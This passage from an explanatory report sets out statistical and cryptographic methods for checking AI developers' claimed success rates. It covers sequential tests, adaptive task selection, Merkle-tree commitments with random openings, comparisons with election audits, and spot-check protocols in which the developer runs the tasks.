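Most cases are less extreme. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task and the evaluator runs each task k times, N results are worth about N/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,950 results are worth about 536. For a claim about the population, each run should therefore use a new task where possible. Repetition is more useful when the claim concerns one fixed list, because the evaluator then wants the success rate on those particular tasks.

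### Claims about many capabilities at once

A developer might claim a 70% success rate in each of 20 programming languages. An evaluator can estimate the average over the languages to within 5 points with 738 runs, drawing the language at random each time. Estimating all 20 rates to within 5 points takes many more runs. To keep the probability that any estimate is off by more than 5 points to 5%, the evaluator can allow each language a 0.25% chance of error, which requires 1,337 runs per language and 26,740 in total.

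Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that when the settings have nothing in common, the number of runs must grow in proportion to the number of settings. Finding only the worst of them is no easier, because the evaluator does not know in advance which one it is.

The evaluator can save runs if the settings overlap, as when several groups of customers send the same kinds of request in different proportions. The evaluator can draw requests from one common mixture and reuse every result for every group, giving more weight to requests that a group sends often. The number of runs is proportional to (1 + V) × ln(m/δ)/ε², where m is the number of groups and V is Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's measure of how far each group's requests differ from the mixture. If each group draws evenly from its own half of a common pool, V is at most 1, so the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.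 The evaluator must know each group's mix of requests for this to work.

Claims that a model follows a rule without exception are harder to check by testing. There are about 1.07 billion ways to add two whole numbers between 0 and 32,767. A model might get all of them right except for one block of 1,001 sums in an unknown place. An evaluator that tried 268,000 sums would have at least a 75% chance of missing the block. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove a general version of this result and show that even very small programs can contain such a block of errors, so knowing that the model is simple does not help. They expect similar limits for neural networks.

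Testing can show that a model always follows a rule only if any model that breaks the rule must break it often. This is true of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten random tests. Nobody has shown that a language model that makes arithmetic mistakes must make them this often, so an evaluator can check the claim that a model gets 99% of sums right, but not the claim that it can add without error.

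### Stopping early

If the model's true rate were 40%, the evaluator would know that the claim of 70% was false long before run 2,952. But it can't recompute an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stop when the answer looks clear. Such an interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate when it is computed once, at a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra computation adds another chance of a miss. With five computations at evenly spaced sample sizes, the chance of at least one miss is about 14%.

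Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, lets an evaluator decide after every run whether to stop. Suppose the evaluator is worried only about exaggeration and wants to distinguish a claimed pass rate of 70% from a true rate of 65%. The evaluator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.70/0.65 after each pass and by 0.30/0.35 after each failure, and accepts the claim if the score reaches 19 or rejects it if the score falls to 1/19. Each kind of error then has a probability of about 5%. By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 470 runs on average if the true rate is 70%, 460 if it is 65% and 170 if it is 60%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 950 for the same error rates. The sequential test's average rises to about 760 if the true rate is halfway between 65% and 70%, and some tests may take many more runs than the average.

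Wald's test gives a verdict but not a good estimate of the success rate. For an estimate, the evaluator can use a confidence sequence, which Hsu and Shekhar (2026) discuss in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with, say, 95% probability, so the evaluator may stop at any point. To build one, the evaluator can open an imaginary betting account for every possible success rate. Each account starts with 1 unit and bets that its rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the bets are fair or worse, and the balance has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator discards every rate whose account reaches 20 and keeps the rest as the interval.

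Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, use a simpler method from clinical trials. They decide in advance how many times to check the results and apply a stricter threshold at each check. They tried it on the stored results of 206 models that handle images and text, on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. Stopping at a margin of 2.5 points cut the number of runs by 80%, to about 2,880, which is close to Hoeffding's figure for the same margin. The reduction is large because the benchmark had many more examples than that margin required.

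The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), ends an evaluation when its estimate is precise enough or has almost stopped improving. Pilditch tested it on nine evaluations of about 200 tasks with ten runs each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and stopping early would have changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. The savings were 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail tests and larger for tests scored on a continuous scale, because each continuous score carries more information.

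These savings partly reflect a looser standard of proof. In the pass-or-fail tests, at most about 820 runs remained. For a model with a 50% success rate, 820 independent runs leave a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points at the 97% confidence level Pilditch used, so that test probably ended because the estimate had almost stopped improving. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch's method also assumes that tasks come in random order and that the evaluator can treat those within a group as interchangeable. When measured success falls below 1%, optstop requires an interval five times narrower, since a rare success may not have appeared yet.

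### Choosing informative tasks

An evaluator learns little from a task that every earlier model has passed, because the new model will almost certainly pass it too. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' results to predict how the new model will do on each question, and pick the more informative questions more often. They correct for this when computing the average, so a question with twice the usual chance of selection counts roughly half as much. Poor predictions make the method less efficient but do not bias the result.

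Hsu and Shekhar needed up to five times fewer queries than uniform sampling for an interval of the same width. At best, this would reduce the 2,952 runs to about 590. The guarantee holds only approximately in small samples, and the method needs a fixed set of questions with results from earlier models. An evaluator that writes new tasks to avoid memorised answers has no such results. Uniform sampling also sometimes did better than the adaptive rules they tried.

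*CELEUS* (2026) combines informative choice with a confidence sequence. A small language model helps predict the large model's scores, and the evaluator grades mainly the outputs where the prediction is uncertain. On three benchmarks, this took 54% to 62% fewer grades than another method that allows stopping at any time. It still needed 3,156 to 5,840 grades for a margin of 2.5 points, more than the fixed sample of 2,952. It also needs the large model's outputs for the whole pool of 68,221 to 127,600 tasks before grading starts. It could help when experts do the grading, but not when the runs themselves are expensive.

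Computerised adaptive testing, which comes from educational exams, saves the most questions and relies on the strongest assumptions. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to medical questions. The test starts with a random question, estimates the model's ability from the answers so far, and then picks the unused question that would most reduce the uncertainty. It stops after a set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar procedure, and Pilditch credits it with cutting the number of questions by up to 90%. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab cites work by Truong and colleagues (2025) in which 50 well-chosen questions led to decisions as accurate as those from thousands.

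Fifty questions can be enough because the method treats ability as one number, or a few, and takes the difficulty of every question as known from earlier models. This lets the evaluator infer the results on thousands of questions it never asked. That inference can be wrong if a new model does well on the questions earlier models found hard but fails some they found easy, and asking more questions of the same kind may not correct it. The textbook lists this drift between generations of models as a problem for students to investigate. A developer could also train its model on the most informative questions. Random sampling from a private set of tasks is slower, but it requires no assumption about how the model works.

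### Checking only the decision that matters

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need the score. If a developer claims that its model is among the best three of 30, the evaluator only has to establish which three are best. Sui and Tang (2026), in *Certify the Decision, Not Every Score*, track the lowest and highest possible score for each candidate and stop when no remaining result could change the chosen set. They use a predictor to suggest which result to look up next, but not to decide when to stop, so a bad prediction adds queries without making the answer wrong.

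They tested the method on stored results for conventional algorithms, ranked by how badly each did in its worst cases. It found the exact top three of 30 classifiers after 630 of 3,150 queries, and the top three of 22 solvers after 981 of 2,200. Even someone who knew all the results in advance would have needed 554 and 834 queries to prove those choices correct. Without data from earlier problems to guide the predictor, the method needed 709 and 1,144 queries.

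Sui and Tang assume that each query returns an exact value and that every unknown value lies within known limits. A language model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so an evaluator would have to replace the exact limits with statistical ones and make more runs. Arviv and colleagues did something similar. They stopped testing a model once it clearly scored below 60 points, and they measured the others to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full set of runs, compared with 50% when they measured every model to within 2 points.

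When a single model's true score is close to its claimed score, an evaluator who insists on certainty needs almost as many runs as testing every task. Suppose a developer claims that its model passes at least 700 of 1,000 listed tasks, and the model's answers never vary. The evaluator can reject the claim with certainty after seeing 301 failures. If the model actually passes 650 tasks, reaching 301 failures takes about 860 runs on average.

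## Fixing the results first and opening a random sample of them (cut-and-choose)

The evaluator may need 2,952 fresh runs to check the claim of 70%, and this makes no use of the 1,000 runs the developer has already done. The evaluator could check some of the developer's stored records instead, but a developer that learns which records the evaluator wants can alter them before handing them over. Cut-and-choose prevents this by making the developer first fix all its records in a way it cannot undo. The evaluator then picks at random which ones to see.

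### Fixing a thousand records with one short code

The developer can fix a record without showing it to anyone by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A developer that has published a transcript's hash therefore cannot substitute another transcript later.

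Cryptographers call a code published for this purpose a commitment. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), a paper on watermarking neural networks, compares a commitment to a locked vault that a sender gives to a receiver. The commitment is binding if the sender cannot change the contents afterwards, and hiding if the receiver cannot look inside without the sender's help. A plain hash is binding but may not hide the record. If a record contains only a known task and a grade, the evaluator can hash the "pass" and "fail" versions and see which one matches the published hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it, and revealing the string only when it opens the record.

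A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one. With eight records, it works like this:

- The developer hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8.
- It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so h1 and h2 give h12, and the others give h34, h56 and h78.
- It does the same again to get h1234 and h5678.
- It hashes those two together to get a single code, the root, and publishes it.

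To open record 3, the developer reveals the record, its random string and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The evaluator hashes the record to get h3, then combines h3 with h4 to get h34, h34 with h12 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, record 3 is the one the developer committed to. The evaluator learns nothing about the contents of the other seven records. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to an opening, so an opening takes 10 hashes for 1,000 records and 20 for a million.

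The exact data that goes into each hash matters. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) includes each record's position in its hash, so that nobody can present record 3 as record 5. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), which uses hashes to fix speed measurements of computer chips, prescribes the order of the fields, the number format and the text encoding. Without these rules, an honest developer could save the same result in two slightly different ways, get two different hashes and fail the check.

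### From the commitment to the verdict

For the claim of 70%, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The developer runs its 1,000 tasks and stores the task, the output and the grade for each.
2. It publishes the root together with a numbered list of the grades. The evaluator counts 700 passes on the list.
3. The evaluator draws some positions at random and announces them.
4. The developer opens the records at those positions.
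5. The evaluator checks each record against the root and the list, and then regrades the output or reruns the task.
6. If a single record fails, the evaluator rejects the claim.

The list of grades is necessary because the root alone does not show how many passes there are. A record that the developer cannot open also counts as a failure, since a dishonest developer could otherwise claim that the file for every invented transcript was lost.

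Rejecting a claim after one failure makes sense when the check has a definite outcome, as when a program tests a piece of code. But a language model can fail a task it passed last week, and two honest graders can disagree about an essay. The evaluator has to allow for innocent differences in such records, and so has to open more of them.

### How many records to open

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false, and the evaluator recognises a false record whenever it opens one. Each random opening has a probability of 1 − f of hitting a genuine record. The probability that k openings all hit genuine records is (1 − f)^k, so the evaluator catches the developer with probability

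1 − (1 − f)^k

As with the runs without a deleted file, 95% detection takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) openings, or roughly 3/f.

| Share of records that are false | Openings for 95% detection | Openings for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

As with fresh runs, the number of openings does not depend on the size of the table. Under the formula, the evaluator may draw the same record twice. An evaluator that avoids repeats needs slightly fewer openings, 57 instead of 59 for a table of 1,000 records.

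The 50 invented passes in the example are 5% of the table, so the evaluator needs to open 59 results. If it worries only about exaggeration, it can sample from the 700 recorded passes, about 7% of which are false, and open only 41.

The evaluator needs only 59 openings because an honest table contains no false records. Fresh runs require a larger sample because even an honestly reported model fails 30% of the time, and the evaluator has to distinguish that from 35%. Unlike fresh runs, however, the openings support only the developer's score on its own 1,000 tasks. The success rate over the whole population of tasks remains uncertain by about 3 points, and by more if the developer chose its tasks badly.

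The figures in the table are also correct only if the evaluator recognises every false record it opens. A developer could give the model the answers to 50 failed tasks before committing, and store the resulting transcripts as genuine successes. If the evaluator recognises only half of such records, f in the formula falls from 5% to 2.5% and the number of openings needed rises from 59 to 119. If it recognises none of them, it can't detect the falsification however many records it opens.

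### Why the draw has to come after the commitment

If the developer knows the 59 positions in advance, it can run those tasks honestly and invent the other 941 results. A regular pattern, such as every seventeenth record, has the same problem. Even if the developer learns only that the sample will come from the first half of the table, it can put all its false records in the second half.

Alpay and Başaran demonstrated this weakness in a related check on matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. To test whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, a verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. The check misses a wrong product at most half the time with one random vector, and at most once in 256 times with eight. Fixing the vectors in advance lets readers repeat the check later, but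 Alpay and Başaran showed that an attacker who knows the vectors can add an error that becomes zero when multiplied by them. A product wrong by half its total size passed the check, and a coordinated version of the attack got past four identical witnesses at once.

They fixed this by computing the vectors from a hash of the claimed result (the Fiat–Shamir method), so the attacker cannot know the vectors before settling on a result. An evaluator could likewise use the Merkle root to derive which positions to open, and would not need to be present for the draw.

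For a table of records, though, the developer can cheat if the root determines which positions are opened. It can compute the root privately, check the positions, and, if they would expose a false record, change one random string to get a new root and a new draw. With 5% false records and 59 openings, about one draw in 20 misses every false record, so the developer needs about 20 attempts. Keeping its chance of success below 5% over a billion attempts would take 463 openings. The evaluator can avoid the extra openings by drawing the positions itself after it receives the root.

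Others must also be able to verify when the developer made the commitment. Adi and colleagues' method for marking networks requires the owner to publish a commitment before anyone uses it to check for the mark, because a cheat could otherwise examine somebody else's network and construct a matching claim. They suggest using a time-stamped public bulletin board, such as a blockchain. If a developer sends its root only to the evaluator, the two may later disagree about which root it was, and the public can't tell who is right.

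### How cryptographers use the unopened items

The name comes from how two children share a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the first has a reason to cut evenly. Cryptographers have used the idea for about half a century. The encyclopedia entry *Cut-and-Choose Protocol* (Crépeau, 2011) cites a paper on digital signatures that Michael Rabin presented at a workshop in 1977.

In the classic form, the checker throws away whatever it opens. *Secure Computation Framework for Multiple Data Providers Against Malicious Adversaries* (Chen and Chen, 2020) describes how this works with garbled circuits. A garbled circuit is an encrypted calculation that one party prepares and another carries out without learning the first party's data. The second party cannot see whether the circuit performs the right calculation, so the first party prepares many copies and commits to them, and the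 second picks some at random for the first to open. If the opened copies are all correct, the second party runs the unopened ones and accepts the result that most of them give. It cannot use the opened copies because opening a copy exposes the secrets that protect the data.

This gives much stronger protection than a check of a results table. Suppose there are 40 copies and the second party opens 20. To change the majority result, a cheat has to corrupt at least 11 copies and have all 11 stay unopened, which has a chance of about 1 in 14,000. In a results table, every record counts towards the score, whether or not it is opened, so each false pass that stays unopened raises the score slightly. Five invented passes among 1,000 records raise the score by half a point, and 59 openings would miss all five about 74% of the time. A random check of a table therefore limits the size of the error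 but doesn't rule out a small one.

A spot check without a commitment gives even less protection, because the developer has to fake only the few transcripts the evaluator asks for. With a commitment, it would have to prepare convincing transcripts for all 50 invented passes before knowing which ones the evaluator would open.

The classic form may be useful for secret test questions. The owner of a secret test could commit to 500 tasks and let an auditor open 60 of them to check that they are fair and have correct answers. Those 60 would no longer be secret, so the owner would drop them and test models on the remaining 440.

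### Checking the steps of a model's computation

Wong and colleagues built PrivaDE for buying and selling training data. A model owner wants to know whether a dataset is worth its price without revealing the model, and the data owner does not want to reveal the data. PrivaDE lets them calculate a score for the data's usefulness together. Each party runs part of the model on its own computer, so each needs evidence that the other did its part correctly.

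The party running the model uses Merkle trees to commit to the inputs, the model's weights and the output of every layer for every input. The other party then draws some inputs at random and, for each input, some layers. For each layer drawn, the first party supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the layer's output follows from its input and weights without revealing any private values. The second party rejects the result if any proof fails. Wong and colleagues call this an audit-style cut-and-choose. The checked computations remain part of the result, just as checked records remain in a results table.

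The check is designed to catch cheating with a probability of about 80% to 95%, depending on how much the checker samples. In the worked example, a model with 10 layers runs on 100 inputs, and the cheat corrupts 10 of them. The checker draws 25 inputs and 6 layers for each, or 150 of the 1,000 layer computations. In the worst case, each corrupted input has an error in only one layer, so a checker that draws that input has a 60% chance of finding the error. Overall, the checker detects the cheat with a probability just above 80% while doing 15% of the work of a complete check.

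Sampling layers does not itself improve detection. If the checker used the same 150 computations to check all 10 layers of 15 inputs, it would catch the cheat about 82% of the time. The saving comes from accepting a nearly one-in-five chance of missing the cheat. Checking single layers may still be practical because proofs for a whole model need a lot of memory.

That example is a calculation. Wong and colleagues also timed the complete protocol on three sets of images, with these results:

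| Images | Parameters in the model | Share of the audited computation checked | Time once both sides are ready | Total time with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,968 | 26–30% | 45 seconds | 13 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 83,126 | 20–26% | 66 seconds | 13 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,727,588 | 30% | 15 minutes | 56 minutes |

The times include steps other than the audit. On MNIST, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the share of computation the second party checked, so checking 30% probably saves around 70% of the time for the proofs. The models are tiny by current standards, and on CIFAR-100 the proofs for just one part of the model took 13 minutes. These results support sampling as a way to reduce work, but they do not show that such proofs are practical for a large language model.

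The settings also work better for catching large frauds than small ones. Wong and colleagues wanted at least an 85% chance of catching a cheat who corrupts 15% of the inputs. A checker who examines 30 of 50 inputs and half the layers would have only about a 50% chance of catching a cheat who corrupted two inputs.

PrivaDE contains a second random check, for biased samples. The data's owner picks 50 items to represent 1,000, and could pick flattering ones. To guard against this, the owner commits to all 1,000 items, and the model's owner then draws 20 at random and asks for proof that each is similar to one of the 50. The check took 28 to 56 seconds. If all 20 pass, the model's owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the items lack a similar representative. An evaluator could in principle use the same method to check that a developer's tasks cover a larger pool, but it would need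 a pool it trusts and a good measure of how similar two tasks are.

### Ballots with and without records

Election auditors also have to choose between taking a fresh sample and checking existing records. Officials can check an election result by examining randomly drawn paper ballots. This check is a risk-limiting audit if it guarantees that the chance of missing a wrong result is at most a stated limit, such as 5%. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) compares the main methods.

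In a polling audit, officials draw ballots and count the votes on them, much as an evaluator counts passes in fresh runs. In a comparison audit, the voting machines have already produced a list of how they read each ballot, and officials draw an entry from the list, find the paper ballot and check whether the two match. The number of ballots needed grows with 1/μ² for polling but only with 1/μ for comparison, where the margin μ is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of ballots in a polling audit, the same rate of growth as for fresh runs, but only doubles it in a comparison audit.

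In close races, polling audits need far more ballots than comparison audits. *DiffSum* (2015) estimates that BRAVO, a common polling method, needs 2 ln(1/α)/μ² ballots, where α is the permitted probability of missing a wrong result and μ is the margin. For a 1% margin and an α of 5%, this is about 60,000 ballots. Fuller and colleagues cite around 1,200 for a comparison audit under the same conditions.

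*The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives figures for the 2016 US presidential election that show how quickly polling audits grow as the margin narrows. For a 90% chance of finishing in one round, BRAVO needs 502 draws in Connecticut, where the margin was 14.3%, and 65,051 in Florida, where it was 1.2%. Florida's margin was about 11.5 times narrower and its sample about 130 times larger, close to the square of 11.5. ATHENA, which is also a polling method, still needs 46,563 draws in Florida.

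The detection formula shows why comparison needs so many fewer checks. If the reported winner leads by 1% but did not really win, at least 0.5% of the entries on the list must be wrong, because changing one vote from one candidate to the other shifts the lead by two votes. By the formula, 598 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong entry. In practice, election audits need about twice as many, probably because they have to tolerate some innocent discrepancies.

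The guarantee has conditions that also matter for AI records. In Fuller and colleagues' model, the voting list is final before sampling starts, and when officials cannot find the ballot for an entry, they treat it as the ballot most damaging to the reported result. Officials also need an independent count of the ballots in each batch, called a ballot manifest. Manifest errors about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit. Fuller and colleagues calculate that counting every ballot by hand takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose rough counts, for example by weight, followed by exact counts of a few random batches. For California at a 3% margin, they calculate that this would make a comparison audit about 438 times faster.

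Officials should also draw their sample from the list rather than from the paper ballots. If several ballots carry the same identification number, they can all match one entry on the list, and other entries may then have no ballot at all. Officials will discover those entries only if they draw from the list and look for the matching ballots. An evaluator should likewise draw positions from the committed table, not from a folder of transcripts. It should also check for duplicates, since a developer could enter one real success under several numbers.

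### What random openings miss

Some claims depend on a single record. Suppose a developer reports that its agent deleted no files in 10,000 runs, but the agent deleted some in one run and the developer altered the record of it. An evaluator who opens 59 records has a 0.6% chance of finding the altered one, and would have to open 9,500 for a 95% chance. A claim that depends on one known success is much easier to check. If the developer says that its model broke into a particular test network, the evaluator can skip the random draw and ask to open the record of that run.

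Commitments also do not reveal runs that the developer left out of the table. Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,077 runs, a success rate of 65%. If the developer drops 77 of the failures before committing, the table shows 700 passes in 1,000 runs, or 70%. Every record is genuine, so the evaluator would find nothing wrong even if it opened all of them. Election officials can check for missing records against an independent count of the ballots, but usually nobody outside the company counts a developer's runs.

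Agreeing on the 1,000 tasks in advance would stop the developer from dropping any, but the developer could still rerun the ones the model failed. If the model has a 65% chance of passing each task on every attempt, the developer would need to rerun only about 77 of the 350 failed tasks to gain 50 more passes. It could then commit to the successful attempts and delete the failed ones. The evaluator could catch this only if every run were logged in a record the developer could not edit.

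## Letting the developer run the long test and checking a short part of it

If the evaluator picks the tasks itself, the developer can't drop the ones its model failed, but the evaluator would normally have to run them too. Instead, the evaluator can ask the developer to run all the tasks, and then recheck a small random part of the results itself. Couteau and colleagues work out how small that part can be.

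### The simple protocol

The simplest version is a plain spot check. For the claim of 70%, it could run as follows:

1. The evaluator draws 11,805 tasks at random from the population and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on every task and reports a pass or a fail for each.
3. The evaluator works out the reported pass rate and rejects the claim unless it lies between 68.75% and 71.25%.
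4. The evaluator picks 119 of the tasks at random, runs the model on them itself and grades the outputs. If any result differs from the developer's report, it rejects the claim.

The developer has to commit to its results by handing over the complete list before it learns which ones the evaluator will recheck. The evaluator makes 119 queries instead of the 2,952 it would need on its own.

To see why a false claim fails, suppose the true rate is below 65%.

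- By Hoeffding's bound, a sample of 11,805 tasks is large enough that the model's real pass rate on it is within 1.25 points of the rate over the population, at least 95% of the time. The model therefore really passes fewer than 66.25% of the tasks on the list.
- To survive step 3, the developer has to report at least 68.75%.
- At least 2.5% of the reported results, or nearly 300, must then be false.
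- Each recheck has at least a 2.5% chance of hitting a false result. By the detection formula for opened records, 119 rechecks miss all of them less than 5% of the time.

This holds for any developer that can't foresee which 119 tasks the evaluator will pick.

An honest developer reports the real pass rate on the list, which differs from 70% by more than 1.25 points at most 5% of the time. The recheck confirms all of its results, provided the same task gives the same result every time. Couteau and colleagues assume this by treating the model and the grader together as one fixed function. Under that assumption, the developer also gains nothing by retrying a failed task.

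### How firm the numbers are

Couteau and colleagues give only orders of magnitude for the number of runs the spot check needs, about 1/g² for the developer and 1/g for the evaluator, where g is the tolerance gap. The figure of 11,805 developer runs comes from their formula for a closely related protocol, 8 ln(2/δ)/g², with g and δ both at 0.05. The evaluator's 119 runs then follow from the detection formula.

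The comparison with 2,952 makes the protocol look slightly better than it is, because that figure is for a total risk of 5%. Under the protocol, a false claim can pass because the sample of tasks was unlucky or because the rechecks missed the false results, and these two risks of 5% add up to 10%. The evaluator can reduce the total to 5% with 146 rechecks and the same 11,805 tasks. Only a sampling error in a cheating developer's favour helps a false claim pass, which halves the risk from the sample to 2.5%, and 146 rechecks reduce the other risk to 2.5%.

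The result also depends on how far the reported rate may differ from the claim. In the protocol that Couteau and colleagues analyse for randomly drawn tasks, the evaluator accepts any reported rate within 2.5 points of the claim, which is half the tolerance gap. A dishonest developer then needs to falsify only 1.25% of the results, and the evaluator needs 239 rechecks to catch it. The margin is wider than necessary, since an honest developer passes 95% of the time with a margin of a quarter of the gap.

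Hoeffding's bound is conservative here too. Under the normal approximation, the developer needs about 5,600 runs instead of 11,805, and an evaluator working alone needs about 1,130 instead of 2,952. The number of rechecks hardly changes, because the detection formula isn't conservative in this way. A fair comparison is therefore 146 queries against 1,130, which reduces the evaluator's queries by a factor of nearly 8 instead of 25.

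Fractions of the gap other than a quarter also work. If the developer runs more tasks, the evaluator can recheck fewer, as these figures for the running example show.

| Reported rate must be within | Tasks the developer runs | Results a cheat must falsify | Rechecks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,612 | 1% | 299 |
| 1.25 points | 11,805 | 2.5% | 119 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 3% | 99 |
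| 0.5 points | 73,778 | 4% | 74 |

The evaluator needs 59 rechecks, the number for a table in which 5% of the records are false, however many tasks the developer runs. The margin also has to stay below 2.5 points, or a cheating developer may not need to falsify anything. The original 1,000 runs estimate the population rate only to within about 3 points, so the developer has to run a much longer test than the one it has already published.

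The developer's help saves the evaluator more work when the error to be caught is smaller. To catch an error of 1 point, an evaluator working alone needs 73,778 runs, 25 times as many as for an error of 5 points. With the developer's help, the evaluator needs 598 rechecks, about five times as many as for a 5-point error, although the developer has to make 295,111 runs.

Couteau and colleagues think it reasonable to have the developer do this work. The developer benefits from a favourable audit, which it may need to deploy or sell the model, and it usually has far more computing power than any evaluator. Because the protocol is sound, the evaluator does not have to trust the developer.

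### Sending a total instead of a list

In Couteau and colleagues' fuller protocol, the developer sends only the total number of passes. The evaluator checks that the total fits the claim, and then the two parties use a second protocol to check that the total is right.

Several existing protocols can do the second job. The easiest to follow is a splitting method by Aaronson, Gur, Rajgopal and Rothblum, which Couteau and colleagues adapt for cases where the two parties grade differently. Suppose there are eight tasks, the model passes five, and the developer claims six. The evaluator asks how many of the six passes are in the first four tasks and how many are in the last four. The two answers must add up to six, so at least one is too high. The evaluator picks one half at random and asks the developer to split it the same way. After three splits, one task remains, and the evaluator runs it.

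The chance that one descent catches a false total is at least the exaggeration as a share of the list. If a developer exaggerates by one pass in eight, for example, each descent has at least a one-in-eight chance of catching it. Catching an exaggeration of 2.5% takes 119 descents. Each descent ends in one run, so this method needs as many runs as the spot check.

The benefit of the fuller protocol is reduced communication. In the spot check, the developer's message grows in proportion to 1/g², while in the best version of the fuller protocol, the data exchanged about results grows roughly in proportion to 1/g. The difference hardly matters for the claim of 70%, because 11,805 passes and fails fit into 1.5 kilobytes and, by a rough count, the 119 descents would exchange about as much. Couteau and colleagues call the saving modest. They want it mainly for generated tasks, where nobody has to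 send the tasks and the list of results would be the longest message left.

The fuller protocol also takes more rounds of questions and answers, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/g. A single-round version needs more rechecks, in proportion to 1/g^(4/3). An evaluator who can receive a small file has little reason to prefer either to the spot check.

### Why no protocol can do much better

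Couteau and colleagues prove that the evaluator's work must grow at least in proportion to 1/g, whatever protocol it uses. They compare a model for which the claim is true with a copy that gives different results on a random 7.5% of the tasks, enough to make the claim false. A developer that has the altered copy can answer every question as if it had the original, and the evaluator will notice only if it runs one of the altered tasks. The altered share is 1.5 times g, so finding an altered task takes a number of runs proportional to 1/g.

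They also prove that the developer and the evaluator together need a number of runs proportional to 1/g², although the developer can do most of them. If far fewer were enough, an evaluator could test the claim alone with that smaller number by also following the honest developer's instructions. This is impossible because testing the claim requires distinguishing two biased coins, which takes about 1/g² tosses.

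These results show how the work grows as the gap shrinks, but they only loosely constrain the exact numbers. With the constants in the proof, the lower bound for a 5-point gap is two evaluator runs, at an allowed error of one third. A better protocol might therefore need fewer than 119 rechecks, but the number would still double each time the gap halves.

Another of their theorems shows that sampling is possible only if there is a small chance of failing an honest developer. Suppose a protocol never rejects a true claim about a long fixed list of tasks. An evaluator who has seen a hundred failures in a row still can't reject a claimed 70% pass rate, because the model might pass most of the tasks that nobody has run. To rule that out, the evaluator and developer together have to run a fixed share of the list, however long it is.

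### Real tasks and generated tasks

The count of 119 doesn't include the work of obtaining tasks. When the tasks come from the real world, such as requests from a chatbot's users, the evaluator, not the developer, must collect all 11,805.

Suppose the model solves 70% of the tasks in one population and 60% in another, because the second contains more hard ones. A developer whose users' tasks come from the second population can answer as if they came from the first. The model and the grader are the same in both cases, so the evaluator can only distinguish them by the tasks it draws, which is again the problem of telling two coins apart. Couteau and colleagues show that the number of tasks it must collect grows with 1/g², regardless of how many questions it asks or how many tasks the developer has. For a 5-point gap and 5% error rates, they prove a minimum of only 35 tasks, far fewer than the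 protocol uses.

An evaluator with real tasks may be worse off with the developer's help. Alone, it has to collect, run and grade 2,952 tasks. With help, it has to collect 11,805 but run and grade only 119, which saves money only if running and grading a task costs more than about three times as much as obtaining it. If the evaluator instead accepts reported rates within 2 points, it collects 4,612 tasks and rechecks 299, which saves money if running and grading a task costs more than about 0.6 times as much as obtaining it. Long agent runs that an expert has to grade probably meet both conditions. Short chats with real users may meet neither, because they are hard to collect and quick to grade. The evaluator also has to send every task to the developer, which could be a problem if the tasks are private or meant for later tests.

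Close to 0% or 100%, the evaluator needs far fewer tasks than 1/g², as with fresh runs. It can run those tasks itself, so the developer's help would save it very little.

Checking takes much less work when the tasks are generated by a program. Couteau and colleagues assume a public program that turns a string of random bits, called a seed, into a task. The same seed always gives the same task, so all possible tasks form an enormous numbered list, and anyone can produce any entry on demand. The developer still has to generate and run thousands of tasks, but the evaluator generates only the ones it rechecks. The number of tasks the evaluator must obtain falls from order 1/g² to order 1/g, the same order as the number it runs and grades.

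The evaluator can send two random numbers, a and b, instead of a list of seeds. Both sides then compute the seed of task j as a·j + b (in a number system with finitely many values). Any two of these seeds are independent, but the whole set is not, so Hoeffding's bound no longer applies. Chebyshev's inequality still applies, but it is weaker. In the running example, it requires 32,000 developer runs instead of 11,805, though the extra runs add no work for the evaluator.

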